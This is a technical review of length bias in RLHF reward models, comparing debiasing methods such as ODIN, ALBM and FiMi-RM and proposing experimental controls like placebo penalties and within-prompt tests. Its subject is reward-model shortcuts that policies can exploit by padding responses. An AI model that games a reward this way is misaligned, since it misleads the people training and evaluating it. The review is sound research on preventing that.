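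Even the right condition can exclude genuine signal. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which readers may find more helpful for that reason. A predictor that is invariant to enthusiasm has to ignore the extra detail because enthusiasm produced it. Veitch and colleagues prove that such a predictor excludes this kind of information even when it is useful in every setting. They also assume that whatever the attribute does not affect is statistically independent of it. If experts tend to write answers that are both more accurate and longer, this assumption fails, and the penalty again discards too much. Requiring counterfactual invariance to length is therefore a decision about what the reward should measure, and a poor one where people value what the extra words contain.

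### Damage from removing a concept

Methods that remove length from a network's hidden states can do more harm than a penalty on the score does. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) studies methods that use a probe, a classifier trained to predict the unwanted concept from those states.

They prove that a probe may use features of the main task even when the concept's own features predict the concept perfectly. The probes in their proof maximise the margin, which is the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. If task features also separate the concept's classes among those examples, giving those features some weight widens the margin. A method that removes whatever the probe uses then removes some of the task features too.

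One such method is null-space projection, which trains a linear probe to predict the unwanted concept, deletes the direction the probe uses from the hidden states, and repeats. In one experiment, the task was to detect whether a sentence contained a number word, and the unwanted concept was sentence length, which was related to the label because adding number words had made the sentences longer. The classifier ignored length at the start, so a good method should not have changed it. Its accuracy eventually fell to chance (50%), and fell faster when length and the label were more strongly related.

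Stopping early did not solve the problem. When the two labels agreed in 80% of examples, the classifier's accuracy began to drop at the seventh removal step. By then, changing the length of a sentence moved the predicted probability by about 25 points, more than with the original classifier. The projections had mixed length into the features that the classifier used.

Adversarial removal failed in a different way. When the task was to detect contradictions between sentences, it reduced but did not eliminate reliance on negation words. It made no significant difference on two sets of tweets. Kumar and colleagues show that the adversary's accuracy can be the same whether or not the concept remains, because the task features also predict the concept.

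Penalizing correlation with length avoids one of these problems because it uses the actual token count instead of a probe's prediction. The proofs also assume fixed hidden states, whereas reward training changes them. The experiments on adversarial removal did not make this assumption, however.

Kumar and colleagues recommend applying the removal method to a model that already ignores the concept and checking for any change. This check is still useful for reward models. A correlation penalty fails it in case B, because the penalty would change a reward model's scores even if the model ranked responses by their content and didn't use length.

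### Guarantees and their assumptions

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which a model can recover the factors that are not spurious. It assumes that hidden factors generate each prompt and response, and that the text determines those factors. It also assumes a surrogate, a measured variable, such as length, that represents the spurious attribute. If changing the surrogate changes the probability of every event that involves the spurious factors, the non-spurious factors are identifiable up to a reversible transformation.

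The proof allows complicated dependence among the factors and requires only two values of the surrogate, but it defines the factors worth keeping as those independent of the surrogate. In the two-feature model, the factor independent of length is u, so perfect recovery would produce the decorrelated score, which has a gold accuracy of 100% in case A and 85.2% in case B. The guarantee is about how completely a method can separate u from length, and it assumes that the reward should measure u.

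Their second result needs no surrogate. It uses several annotators, each of whom judges by a linear combination of some of the factors, and recovers the factors that all of them use. These are exactly the genuine factors if every annotator considers every genuine factor and no spurious factor influences all of them. Case A violates this condition because every annotator favours length. The method can also miss a genuine factor if even one annotator ignores it.

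Ng and colleagues' practical method, CARD, trains an autoencoder to compress each text into a few variables and reconstruct the text from them. CARD keeps some of these variables independent of the surrogate and trains a reward model on those alone. In simulated data, the recovered and true factors predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 is perfect.

The researchers also trained small reward models on text in which agreeing with the user was correlated with being correct, then varied this correlation in the test data. CARD's lowest accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model and 54% for Wang and colleagues' penalty. When the correlation was between sentiment and a product feature, the lowest accuracies were 60%, 31% and 34%. Because the researchers created these correlations themselves, the results support the method for cases where the attribute really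 is spurious.

Even when two properties can be separated in principle, doing so may take a great deal of data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that answers which are both complete and short are rare, so few examples in a dataset separate completeness from length. They measured the effect of such overlap on two other properties, truthfulness and instruction-following, using labels from a known weighted sum of the two and varying their correlation in the training data. On test pairs where the correlation was negative, accuracy fell from 64.5% with uncorrelated training data to 59.7% at a correlation of 0.6 and 57.8% at 0.9. The correlation in the full dataset was 0.63.

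### When the right length depends on the question

Both cases give length the same effect for every prompt, but a summary should be more concise than a story. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar represent this with a reward that depends on how far a response is from an ideal conciseness that differs between tasks. Bu and colleagues argue that methods that suppress length equally for all questions lose accuracy for this reason.

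Suppose that half of the prompts ask for essays, where length ℓ adds 0.5ℓ to quality, and half ask factual questions, where length adds nothing. If the annotators are unbiased, their choices show a slope of 0.5 for essays and zero for factual questions. A correction that subtracts the same amount per word on every prompt must subtract 0.25ℓ to bring the average correlation to zero. Gold accuracy then falls from 100% to 93.0% on essays and 92.2% on factual questions, where the model now scores short answers too highly. Fein and colleagues found a similar reversal in newer reward models and suggest that efforts to remove verbosity from training data caused it.

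In this example, a length score weighted by prompt, like the one in Bu and colleagues' ALBM, can represent the annotators' judgement exactly. But if the annotators also favour length by 0.5ℓ on factual questions, the slope in the labels is the same for both kinds of prompt. A prompt weight learned from those labels would keep the bias on factual questions as well as the genuine signal on essays. Full decorrelation would raise gold accuracy on factual questions from 85.2% to 100% and lower it on essays from 100% to 85.2%. The average would stay at 92.6%, so neither change would be visible even in overall gold accuracy.

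Bu and colleagues' evidence does not fully separate a need for longer responses from a bias toward them. They divide their test data into length-sensitive and length-neutral pairs by the relative lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, not by the type of question. In case A, a perfect correction differs from the annotators' choices on 22.8% of the pairs where they chose the longer response and on none of the others. More errors on pairs with a longer chosen response therefore don't prove that a method has removed something people need.

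They also compared questions in four categories: academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. They lengthened one response in each pair and shortened the other to measure how much each reward model relied on length. ALBM's reliance on length followed the differences in human ratings between categories more closely than ODIN's did. This is good evidence that the prompt weight adapts to annotators' habits, whether or not those habits reflect what readers need.

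## What two-head reward models have achieved in tests

At least five research groups have trained ODIN reward models, four of them as a baseline for their own method. ODIN lowered the pooled correlation between score and length wherever the groups measured it before and after. Label accuracy fell by anywhere from zero to about six percentage points, and some of the smallest drops came in tests where ODIN left most of the preference for longer responses in place.

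### ODIN on OpenAssistant

Chen and colleagues ran the original test in 2024. They trained their reward models from Vicuna-7B, a chat model, on 22,065 pairs from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. Labelers preferred the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. The last column below can be calculated from that share and the two accuracies before it.

| Reward model | Pearson correlation with length | Label accuracy | Accuracy, chosen response longer | Accuracy, chosen response shorter | Longer response scored higher |
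|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.451 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% | 78% |
| ODIN without orthogonality term | −0.05 | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% | 74% |
| ODIN | −0.03 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% | 73% |

Weighting the two groups by 66% and 34% gives overall accuracies of 70.7%, 70.2% and 69.8%, which match the reported totals to within about 0.6 points. The rank correlations also fell, from 0.42 and 0.34 for the ordinary model to less than 0.01 for ODIN.

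Length still affected how ODIN's quality head ranked responses within pairs, even though its scores had a correlation of only −0.03 with length. When labelers chose the shorter response, the head matched their choice only 45.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Over all pairs, it scored the longer response higher about 73% of the time, more often than the labelers chose it. A length-neutral score with the same label accuracy would have matched about 65% of the labelers' choices when they preferred the longer response and 78% when they preferred the shorter one.

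Offsets between prompts probably hide this preference from the pooled correlation. If length and score were jointly normal within prompts, a share of 73% would correspond to a within-prompt correlation of about 0.66, down from 0.77 for the ordinary model. Some of the remaining preference may be justified, since longer answers in OpenAssistant may often be better, but the result does not show that the quality head ignores length.

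### Language models trained with ODIN

Chen and colleagues then used the reward models to train Vicuna-7B by reinforcement learning, with two algorithms, PPO and ReMax. GPT-4 compared the trained models' responses with those of the original Vicuna-7B on 300 open-ended prompts, with each pair presented in both orders. The win score was 50 plus the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

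Because GPT-4 favours longer responses, the researchers tried many training settings and compared the best win score at each average length. With both algorithms, ODIN's best scores were higher at every average length from 210 tokens up, even though the ordinary reward model was tuned more extensively and used two standard devices, a cap on the reward and a fixed penalty per token.

The comparison with the per-token penalty is the most informative, because a quality head can satisfy ODIN's objective by subtracting such a penalty from the ordinary score. The penalty improved the ordinary model's results, but less than ODIN did under the same reinforcement learning settings. The researchers ran fewer experiments with the penalty, so they may not have found its best value.

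Human raters also compared the best models directly at average lengths between 230 and 260 tokens, with a length penalty again added to the ordinary reward. They preferred the ODIN-trained model in all five pairings, most clearly at 260 tokens. The study was small, with eight college students judging 90 samples each under guidelines that listed brevity among the criteria. That gives 720 ratings, but three ratings for each of 60 prompts in five pairings would require 900. With 60 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about six percentage points.

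Comparing models at equal response length reduces the effect of a judge's bias toward long answers, but it does not show that ODIN stops responses from growing. The starting model averaged 220 tokens, and one of the best ODIN-trained models averaged 260. On four standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, models trained with the two kinds of reward differed by less than one point at equal length.

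### ODIN and ALBM on WebGPT

Bu and colleagues tested ODIN again in 2025, with the same base model and the WebGPT dataset of about 19,600 pairs. They compared it with their own ALBM, which adds the length score back with a weight that depends on the prompt, and with an ordinary reward model trained on length-balanced pairs. The last column assumes that labelers chose the longer response in 59% of the test pairs, a share at which the reported accuracies agree to within about half a point.

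| Reward model | Spearman correlation with length | Label accuracy | Failures, chosen response longer | Failures, chosen response shorter | Longer response scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.51 | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 74% |
| Length-balanced data | −0.11 | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 48% |
| ODIN | −0.07 | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 48% |
| ALBM | −0.02 | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 60% |

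In this study, ODIN did remove the preference for longer responses within pairs, but label accuracy fell by 4.3 points. ALBM had the pooled correlation closest to zero, yet it favoured the longer response in 60% of pairs, about as often as the labelers did. In both studies, the pooled correlation poorly predicted how the model behaved within pairs.

ODIN's failures on "length-sensitive" pairs, the ones where the chosen response is longer, rose from 19% to 45%. Bu and colleagues conclude from this that ODIN overcorrects, but any method that stops favouring longer responses will fail on more of these pairs.

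A length-neutral score that lost no label accuracy, and so still matched 62.2% of the choices, would fail on 39.6% of the length-sensitive pairs. About 20 points of the 26-point rise in ODIN's failures would therefore occur even without any loss of overall accuracy.

This objection doesn't apply to some results, because they don't depend on how the researchers divided the pairs. One is the overall fall in label accuracy, although a perfect correction of biased labels would also lower accuracy. Such a correction is a less likely explanation for the Vicuna-13B test, where ODIN's label accuracy fell from 63.3% to 58.7% while the correlation with length fell only from 0.27 to 0.23. Unless the pooled correlation hides a larger change within prompts, ODIN lost accuracy without removing much of the length preference.

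The objection also doesn't apply to the comparison of trained language models, because GPT-4o judged newly written responses. Against a language model trained with the ordinary reward, the model trained with ODIN won 28% of comparisons and lost 31%, the one trained with ALBM won 37% and lost 28%, and the one trained with the length-balanced reward won 25% and lost 45%. Responses averaged 261 tokens for the ordinary model, 228 for ALBM, 206 for ODIN and only 125 for the length-balanced model. If GPT-4o favours longer responses, these results understate how well ODIN and ALBM did against the ordinary reward, but they may also overstate how well ALBM did relative to ODIN.

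The sample was probably too small to settle the matter. All the win rates for the two subsets are multiples of two points, and the overall rates are their averages, which suggests 50 prompts in each subset. With 100 prompts, ODIN's margin of −3 points and ALBM's of +9 each have a standard error of about 8. ODIN lost by 14 points on prompts from length-sensitive pairs and won by 8 on the others. This difference of 22 points has a standard error of about 15, so it is only weak evidence that some questions need longer answers.

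ALBM did not consistently beat the ordinary model in label accuracy either. It was ahead by 1.0 point on WebGPT and by 1.7 on conversations from HH-RLHF, but behind by 1.7 on Stack Exchange answers. On WebGPT with two other base models, it was behind by 1.2 and 0.3 points. It beat ODIN in all five tests, by 2.1 to 5.3 points.

### FiMi-RM and ODIN on HH-RLHF

Zhao and colleagues published FiMi-RM at the ACL conference in July 2026 and compared it with ODIN on conversations from HH-RLHF. They trained each reward model on 30,000 pairs and tested it on about 5,000. The chosen response was longer in 58% of the test pairs.

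| Base model | Reward model | Label accuracy | Accuracy, chosen response longer | Accuracy, chosen response shorter | Longer response scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 57% |
| Gemma2-9B | Ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% | 69% |
| Gemma2-9B | ODIN | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% | 63% |
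| Gemma2-9B | FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% | 54% |

ODIN made little difference with Qwen and somewhat more with Gemma, while FiMi-RM came closer to neutrality on length with both. Zhao and colleagues take FiMi-RM's lower accuracy on pairs with a longer chosen response as a sign that it has dropped the shortcut. Bu and colleagues took the same kind of change as a sign of damage, and preference labels alone are not enough to determine which interpretation is right.

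Zhao and colleagues also tested the reward models by best-of-8 selection. GPT-4 compared the selected responses with ordinary ones on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, and a statistical adjustment removed the estimated effect of length on its judgments. With Qwen, the adjusted win rate was 68.3% for the ordinary reward model, 71.4% for ODIN and 72.6% for FiMi-RM. With Gemma, the rates were 62.9%, 63.5% and 66.7%. ODIN and FiMi-RM both selected shorter responses than the ordinary reward model did.

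The researchers then relabelled 8,000 pairs with each reward model and trained language models on the new labels by direct preference optimisation. Training on ODIN's labels produced adjusted win rates only 0.4 and 0.6 points above those from the ordinary model's labels, while FiMi-RM's labels produced gains of 3.6 and 2.1 points. FiMi-RM's largest gain came from reinforcement learning with Qwen, where the adjusted win rate rose from 58.8% to 67.4% and responses became 22% shorter. That test did not include ODIN.

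One variant of FiMi-RM helps test whether a second head is useful by replacing the learned curve with a straight line in length. Correlation with a straight line in length has the same absolute value as correlation with length, so this variant is a one-head reward model with an ordinary correlation penalty. In best-of-8 selection with Qwen, it reached an adjusted win rate of 71.7%, compared with 71.4% for ODIN and 72.6% for the full FiMi-RM. With 805 instructions, each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so neither ODIN's length head nor FiMi-RM's learned curve had a clear advantage. The training schedules also differed, so this is weak evidence about the heads alone.

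### Comparison with subtracting length from the ordinary score

The published accuracies allow a rough check of whether these methods did more than subtract a length penalty from the ordinary score. The check uses the differences between the two responses in a pair in length, in ordinary score and in whatever decides the labeler's choice, including noise. If these three differences are jointly normal, any two of them have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is their correlation, so the correlations can be calculated from the published shares of pairs in which they agree.

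For WebGPT, the correlation is 0.279 between length and choice, 0.375 between ordinary score and choice, and 0.681 between ordinary score and length. Subtracting length until the score no longer depends on it leaves a correlation with the choice of

(0.375 − 0.681 × 0.279) / √(1 − 0.681²) = 0.252,

which corresponds to a label accuracy of 58.1%. Subtracting slightly more, so that the score favours the longer response in 48% of pairs as ODIN's did, gives 57.7%. ODIN's actual accuracy was 57.9%. The table repeats the calculation for the other tests, each time subtracting just enough length to match the method's own share of pairs.

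| Test | Method | Actual label accuracy | Label accuracy expected from subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, Vicuna-7B | ODIN | 69.2% | 69.6% |
| WebGPT, Vicuna-7B | ODIN | 57.9% | 57.7% |
| WebGPT, Vicuna-7B | ALBM | 63.2% | 60.6% |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-7B | ODIN | 70.1% | 70.1% |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-7B | FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 69.6% |
| HH-RLHF, Gemma2-9B | ODIN | 67.8% | 66.3% |
| HH-RLHF, Gemma2-9B | FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 65.1% |

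In three of its four tests, ODIN predicted the labels about as well as subtraction would. ALBM did better than subtraction would, and so did both methods with Gemma, which suggests that training made some additional use of content. The normality assumption is crude, so gaps of less than a point mean little.

The calculation also explains why ODIN seemed to lose so little accuracy in the original test. Removing length completely from the ordinary OpenAssistant score would have lowered label accuracy to about 61%. ODIN stayed at 69.2% because it kept most of the length preference.

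### Tests with known answers and other cues

All the accuracies above measure agreement with people's choices, which may be biased. Yang and colleagues tested ODIN as a baseline on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to math problems, so their accuracies are gold accuracies. An ordinary reward model trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B ranked 67.9% of pairs correctly on problems like those in training and 83.0% on other problem sets. ODIN ranked 68.8% and 83.2%, so it lost no detectable signal about correctness and gained at most a little.

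This is reassuring, but the bias in these data was unusual because the baseline reward models tended to score longer solutions lower. The test therefore provides little evidence about removing a preference for length. The researchers also grouped correct solutions by length and calculated each group's average score on a normalised scale. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.12 for ODIN and 0.03 for their own CausalRM. Harder problems may need longer solutions, so part of this variation may come from differences between problems.

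They also tested ODIN with an artificial opening phrase that had lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points. When the phrase was specified as its shortcut, ODIN recovered about two thirds of that loss. InfoRM performed equally well without the phrase being specified.

Ye and colleagues compared language models trained with ODIN to ones trained with their own reward model, PRISM, which has a correlation penalty but no length head. The models trained with PRISM had higher win rates on AlpacaEval, but the researchers report this only in a plot without error bars. PRISM also repeats the pattern in ODIN's original test. Its scores had almost no correlation with length on RM-Bench, yet it was 90.6% accurate on the Easy split and 46.9% on Hard, where the wrong response has the richer style.

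### Results side by side

Arrows in the table point from the ordinary reward model's figure to the named method's figure. "Adjusted wins" are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval with best-of-8 selection.

| Model | Data | Correlation with length | Accuracy | Policy result | Missing controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN, Vicuna-7B | OpenAssistant | 0.45 → −0.03 | 70.1% → 69.2% | Human raters preferred it at matched average length | Within-prompt correlation, gold accuracy |
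| ODIN, Vicuna-7B | WebGPT | 0.51 → −0.07 | 62.2% → 57.9% | 28% wins and 31% losses, with responses 21% shorter | Within-prompt correlation, gold accuracy, matched length |
| ALBM, Vicuna-7B | WebGPT | 0.51 → −0.02 | 62.2% → 63.2% | 37% wins and 28% losses, with responses 13% shorter | Within-prompt correlation, gold accuracy, matched length |
| ODIN, Qwen2.5-7B | HH-RLHF | Not reported | 70.1% → 70.1% | Adjusted wins 68.3% → 71.4% | Any correlation, gold accuracy |
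| FiMi-RM, Qwen2.5-7B | HH-RLHF | Not reported | 70.1% → 69.8% | Adjusted wins 68.3% → 72.6% | Any correlation, gold accuracy |
| ODIN, Gemma2-9B | HH-RLHF | Not reported | 66.4% → 67.8% | Adjusted wins 62.9% → 63.5% | Any correlation, gold accuracy |
| FiMi-RM, Gemma2-9B | HH-RLHF | Not reported | 66.4% → 67.3% | Adjusted wins 62.9% → 66.7% | Any correlation, gold accuracy |
| ODIN, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics solutions | Not reported | 67.9% → 68.8% (gold) | None | Within-prompt correlation, policy test |

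## Running the controls on the reward model itself

The published results leave open whether a penalty removed the preference for longer responses, hid it behind prompt-only offsets, or changed the scores in a way unrelated to length. Controls can distinguish these explanations. Some require training extra reward models with one part of the method changed, and others test the finished model on responses with a known difference in length or quality.

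### Heads and penalties

A two-head reward model has both a second head and a correlation penalty, and either could cause a given result. Separating their effects requires training one-head and two-head models, each with and without the penalty. All four versions need the same base model, training pairs, data order and number of updates.

An extra head changes training even when it has no purpose, so the controls include a version with two heads and no penalty. Both heads receive the same gradient g, so with a learning rate of η, each step changes the sum of their weights by −2ηg, twice as much as in a one-head model. This faster learning in the output layer could improve or harm the reward model by itself. If the penalty is what reduces reliance on length, the unpenalised quality head should rely on length about as much as an ordinary reward model does.

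This control can mislead if the heads start from large random weights. The initial difference between the two weight vectors then stays in the quality head's scores and lowers their correlation with both length and quality, so measuring gold accuracy will reveal the problem.

The version with one head and a penalty shows whether the length head is needed. Zhao and colleagues tested a similar version, the linear variant of FiMi-RM, and it did about as well as ODIN. Another baseline, which takes even less compute, subtracts length from an ordinary model's finished scores. If a two-head model is no more accurate than this baseline when both have the same remaining preference for length, the second head and the penalty have not helped.

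### Placebo penalties

To create a placebo penalty, the developer shuffles the recorded lengths among all the training responses and trains with the same penalty on the shuffled values. This tests whether any extra loss term would have had the same effect, for example by adding noise to training. If the effect comes from removing length, only the real penalty should change gold accuracy and the preference for longer responses. If both penalties raise or lower accuracy equally, the change has nothing to do with length.

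*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows why the placebo is necessary, though it studies a different kind of training. It used reinforcement learning to train language model agents on household tasks in a text game, and some agents also had an auxiliary loss for predicting their next observation. Agents trained to predict the true observations succeeded in 69.3% of test games, compared with 49.5% without the auxiliary loss. But the success rate was 76.0% when the targets were shuffled between situations and 73.4% when they were random strings, so the gain is not evidence that the agents understood the environment better. Extra computation did not explain the gain either, since doubling the passes through the data without an auxiliary target gave 48.9%.

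Over three random seeds, the averages were 60.9% with true targets, 61.8% with shuffled ones and 70.6% with random strings. The auxiliary loss helped, but not because of the information in its targets. With a larger model, however, two of three runs with true targets collapsed to zero success, while the run with shuffled targets trained normally.

This study shows that an auxiliary loss can help for reasons unrelated to its content. It involved no reward model, shortcut or correlation penalty, so it is not evidence that ODIN's gains are placebo effects.

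Placebos do not always do as well as the real signal. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) trained a small language model on its own correct solutions, weighting some more heavily using a score based on the model's token probabilities. This raised accuracy by 1.93 points (95% interval 0.44 to 3.44) over weighting the same solutions equally.

A fair placebo needs a gradient on the scores about as large as the real penalty's. ODIN's penalty on |ρ| meets this requirement because the size of its gradient is proportional to √(1 − ρ²), which is 0.89 at a correlation of 0.45 and 1 at zero. Squaring the penalty multiplies the gradient by 2|ρ|. With shuffled lengths and a batch of 128, |ρ| averages about 0.07, so a squared placebo's gradient is only about a sixth as large as that of the real squared penalty at 0.45.

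*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a similar weakness in its own control. During training, the researchers blocked either a few internal directions linked to harmful behaviour or, as a control, random directions. The random directions carried much less of the network's activity, so the comparison could not show whether the directions linked to harmful behaviour mattered specifically or whether blocking any heavily used directions would have worked.

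Shuffled lengths also differ from real ones in that the text does not determine them, so ODIN's length head cannot learn to predict them and has little to absorb. A second placebo should use an irrelevant feature that the network can compute from the text, such as the share of words beginning with a letter from A to M. The developer has to check that this share is unrelated to length and to the labels within prompts.

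The number of such words would be a bad choice because it rises with length. *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?* (2026) reports a similar mistake in a study of locating software bugs. The researchers had planned to use random weights as a control, but these weights had a median rank correlation of 0.97 with the number of features attached to each line of code. They added a control that shuffled the learned weights among the features.

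A third placebo, which tests for per-prompt offsets, swaps the two recorded lengths in a random half of the pairs. Each prompt keeps its average length, but the recorded lengths no longer indicate which response is longer. A pooled penalty can still lower the correlation with these lengths by adding offsets. If the real penalty doesn't reduce the preference for longer responses within pairs more than this placebo does, offsets probably explain the fall in the pooled correlation.

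### Penalty strength and repeated runs

A bad result at a single penalty weight could come from the method or from the chosen weight, so a sweep is needed, with otherwise identical models trained at weights such as 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10. If the penalty removes only a shortcut, gold accuracy should rise as reliance on length falls, then level off. If it also removes genuine signal, gold accuracy may peak at a moderate weight or fall from the start. If it hides the shortcut, the pooled correlation will fall while within-prompt dependence stays the same.

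Fein and colleagues ran a sweep of this kind on a correction applied to reward models after training. They subtracted the directions linked to stated confidence from the hidden states. A strength of 1 removes these directions completely, and 1.5 overshoots. They then measured the correlation between the confidence level a model preferred for correct answers and its accuracy on the question.

| Reward model | No correction | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 | Strength 1.5 |
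|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

If only strength 1 had been tested, the correction would have seemed to help the first model and harm the other two. At half strength, it helped the first two models and left the third about the same.

A developer who picks the best weight from a sweep and reports its accuracy on the same test pairs can overstate that accuracy, since the best of six noisy results is partly luck. Label accuracy is also a poor criterion for choosing the weight, because it usually falls even when a penalty works perfectly.

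Results also vary with the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Training every version with the same seeds and subtracting the results seed by seed removes the variation they share. In Wang's study, the auxiliary loss with true targets changed the success rate by +19.8, +24.4 and −1.6 points, a mean of +14.2 with a standard error of 8.0. With only three seeds, the 95% interval runs from about −20 to +49, so even a gain of this size is uncertain.

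Reward models seem to vary less. In the mathematics tests by Yang and colleagues, who developed CausalRM, an ordinary reward model's average accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.3 points over three runs. If two methods vary by this amount independently, three runs of each give a margin of error of about ±1 point on the difference between them. ODIN's 0.9-point gain in those tests would fall just within that margin.

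Each seed also needs its own placebo. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* used the same random directions for all three seeds and acknowledges that this gives one draw of the control, not three. An interval over test questions, like the one Gwak and Ritter report, likewise omits variation between training runs.

### Testing whether the shortcut has gone

After training, the most basic test measures how much the reward model's score depends on length among responses to the same prompt. The developer samples many responses per prompt from the language model that the reward is meant to improve. For each prompt, they calculate the correlation between score and length, the slope of score on length, and how often the longer of two responses scores higher. This test exposes per-prompt offsets, which can lower the correlation pooled across prompts but don't change these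 within-prompt measures.

Lamparth and colleagues re-examined an earlier correction that fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it from the score. On AlpacaEval prompts, the correction reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length, pooled across prompts, from 0.316 to 0.037 for five reward models. Within prompts, however, the four newer models tended to score shorter responses higher after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. On school mathematics problems, all five models tended to score longer responses higher after the correction, and the four newer models' correlations were larger than before.

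The length correction that Fein and colleagues tested reduced the average absolute within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.007 on mathematics problems. Yet for Skywork-Llama-8B, the pooled rank correlation on another benchmark rose from 0.267 to 0.305. Someone who looked only at the pooled figure would think the correction had made this model worse.

Scores can have a curved dependence on length even when the correlation between them is near zero. To check for this, the developer trains a flexible predictor, such as an ensemble of decision trees, to estimate the probabilities that a response is in the shortest, middle or longest third of responses to its prompt. The only input is the response's score minus the prompt's average score. Predicting a single length would miss the dependence in the earlier example, where scores peaked at 300 words, because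 low-scoring responses also averaged 300 words.

The developer then shuffles the lengths within each prompt and retrains the predictor. If score and length are independent within prompts, the real lengths should be no easier to predict than the shuffled ones.

A weak predictor or too few responses can also produce this result. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), which uses a similar shuffled control to study neural network training, adds signals of known strength and checks how much its test can detect. A developer can do the same for a reward model by adding length bonuses of different sizes to the scores and finding the smallest one that the predictor can detect.

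The predictor should use the scores, not the hidden states. ODIN trains its hidden states to represent length for the length head, so a predictor will be able to predict length from them even if the quality head doesn't use it.

Neither test shows why the reward still depends on a feature such as length, since longer responses may be better. Rewriting responses to change only that feature can show why, if the developer rewrites in both directions so that accidental changes cancel out. If the reward does not depend on length itself, a padded response should not score higher than the original.

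Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, tested whether changing a response's length reverses a reward model's preference. They had GPT-4o-mini lengthen or shorten responses without changing their meaning, for example by adding filler or removing repetition. They called a pair length-biased if more than half of these edits reversed the reward model's choice, and 47.4% of 49,861 pairs met this criterion.

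That figure needs a control too, because any edit may reverse the order of two responses with almost equal scores. Paraphrases of the same length would show how many reversals come from rewording alone, and only the excess over that rate is evidence of a length bias.

### Matched pairs

A fall in label accuracy after adding a penalty may only mean that the model no longer copies the labelers' bias. To help rule this out, the developer can compare accuracy with and without the penalty on held-out pairs whose responses differ in length by less than about 5%. Length can explain few of the choices in these pairs, so accuracy should stay the same if the penalty has removed only the effect of length. If accuracy falls, the penalty has also damaged signal unrelated to length.

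Measuring accuracy on length-matched pairs cannot detect the loss of genuine preference signal that varies with length. In the two-case model, decorrelation changes the ranking of two responses only when their lengths differ, so this accuracy stays the same whether or not longer responses are truly better.

*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) explains that when two features tend to occur together, the effect of one with the other held fixed can be estimated only from pairs that differ in the first and match in the second. To measure the effect of length, a developer therefore needs responses with equally good content but different lengths.

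Pairs of responses that people rated as equally good are one source of controls. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for language models that judge responses, includes such pairs. When people called a comparison a tie and the judge did not, the judge chose the longer response 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. If the people's ratings were not biased by length, a judge without length bias would choose the longer response in about half of these pairs.

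If raters favour length but rate two responses as tied, the shorter one must have better content, and an unbiased reward model should score it higher. A model that scores the longer response higher in half of these ties may therefore have the same bias as the raters.

Developers can also construct both kinds of pair. Kim and colleagues made about 474,000 pairs with the same content and different lengths, and 471,000 with similar lengths and different content. For the second kind, GPT-4o-mini made edits such as removing details or substituting other information. A classifier then checked whether the edits had kept or changed the meaning as intended. It accepted about 99% of the pairs, so either the edits were very good or the classifier was lenient, and human reviewers should check a sample to find out which.

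Their results also show why a test for the shortcut is not enough. They retrained ODIN on a smaller language model and tested it on pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter response. ODIN scored the preferred response higher in 46.3% of these pairs, far more often than an ordinary reward model, which did so in 24.9%. On RewardBench, a general benchmark of response pairs, ODIN averaged 49.6% and the ordinary model 48.6%. Random guessing would score about 50% on both tests, so the results do not show that ODIN's quality head kept any signal about quality.

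### New labels and checkable answers

Existing labels cannot separate bias from quality, so a developer can collect new labels for the same pairs. The developer gives a random half of the raters the usual instructions and tells the others that extra length has no value in itself. The second group also earns a bonus for correct answers on hidden check pairs, some of which contain a padded response. The reward model's accuracy on the first group's labels should fall whether the penalty has removed only the shortcut or genuine signal as well. Its accuracy on the second group's labels should rise if the penalty has removed only the shortcut, but may fall if it has also removed genuine signal.

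Instructions can shift a bias instead of removing it. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) describes an experiment in which two language model judges were told not to consider the length of a conversation. The judges then favoured shorter interviews only minimally, but they still had a stronger preference for interviews with longer individual utterances. Human raters may respond differently, but the new labels need the same checks as the old ones.

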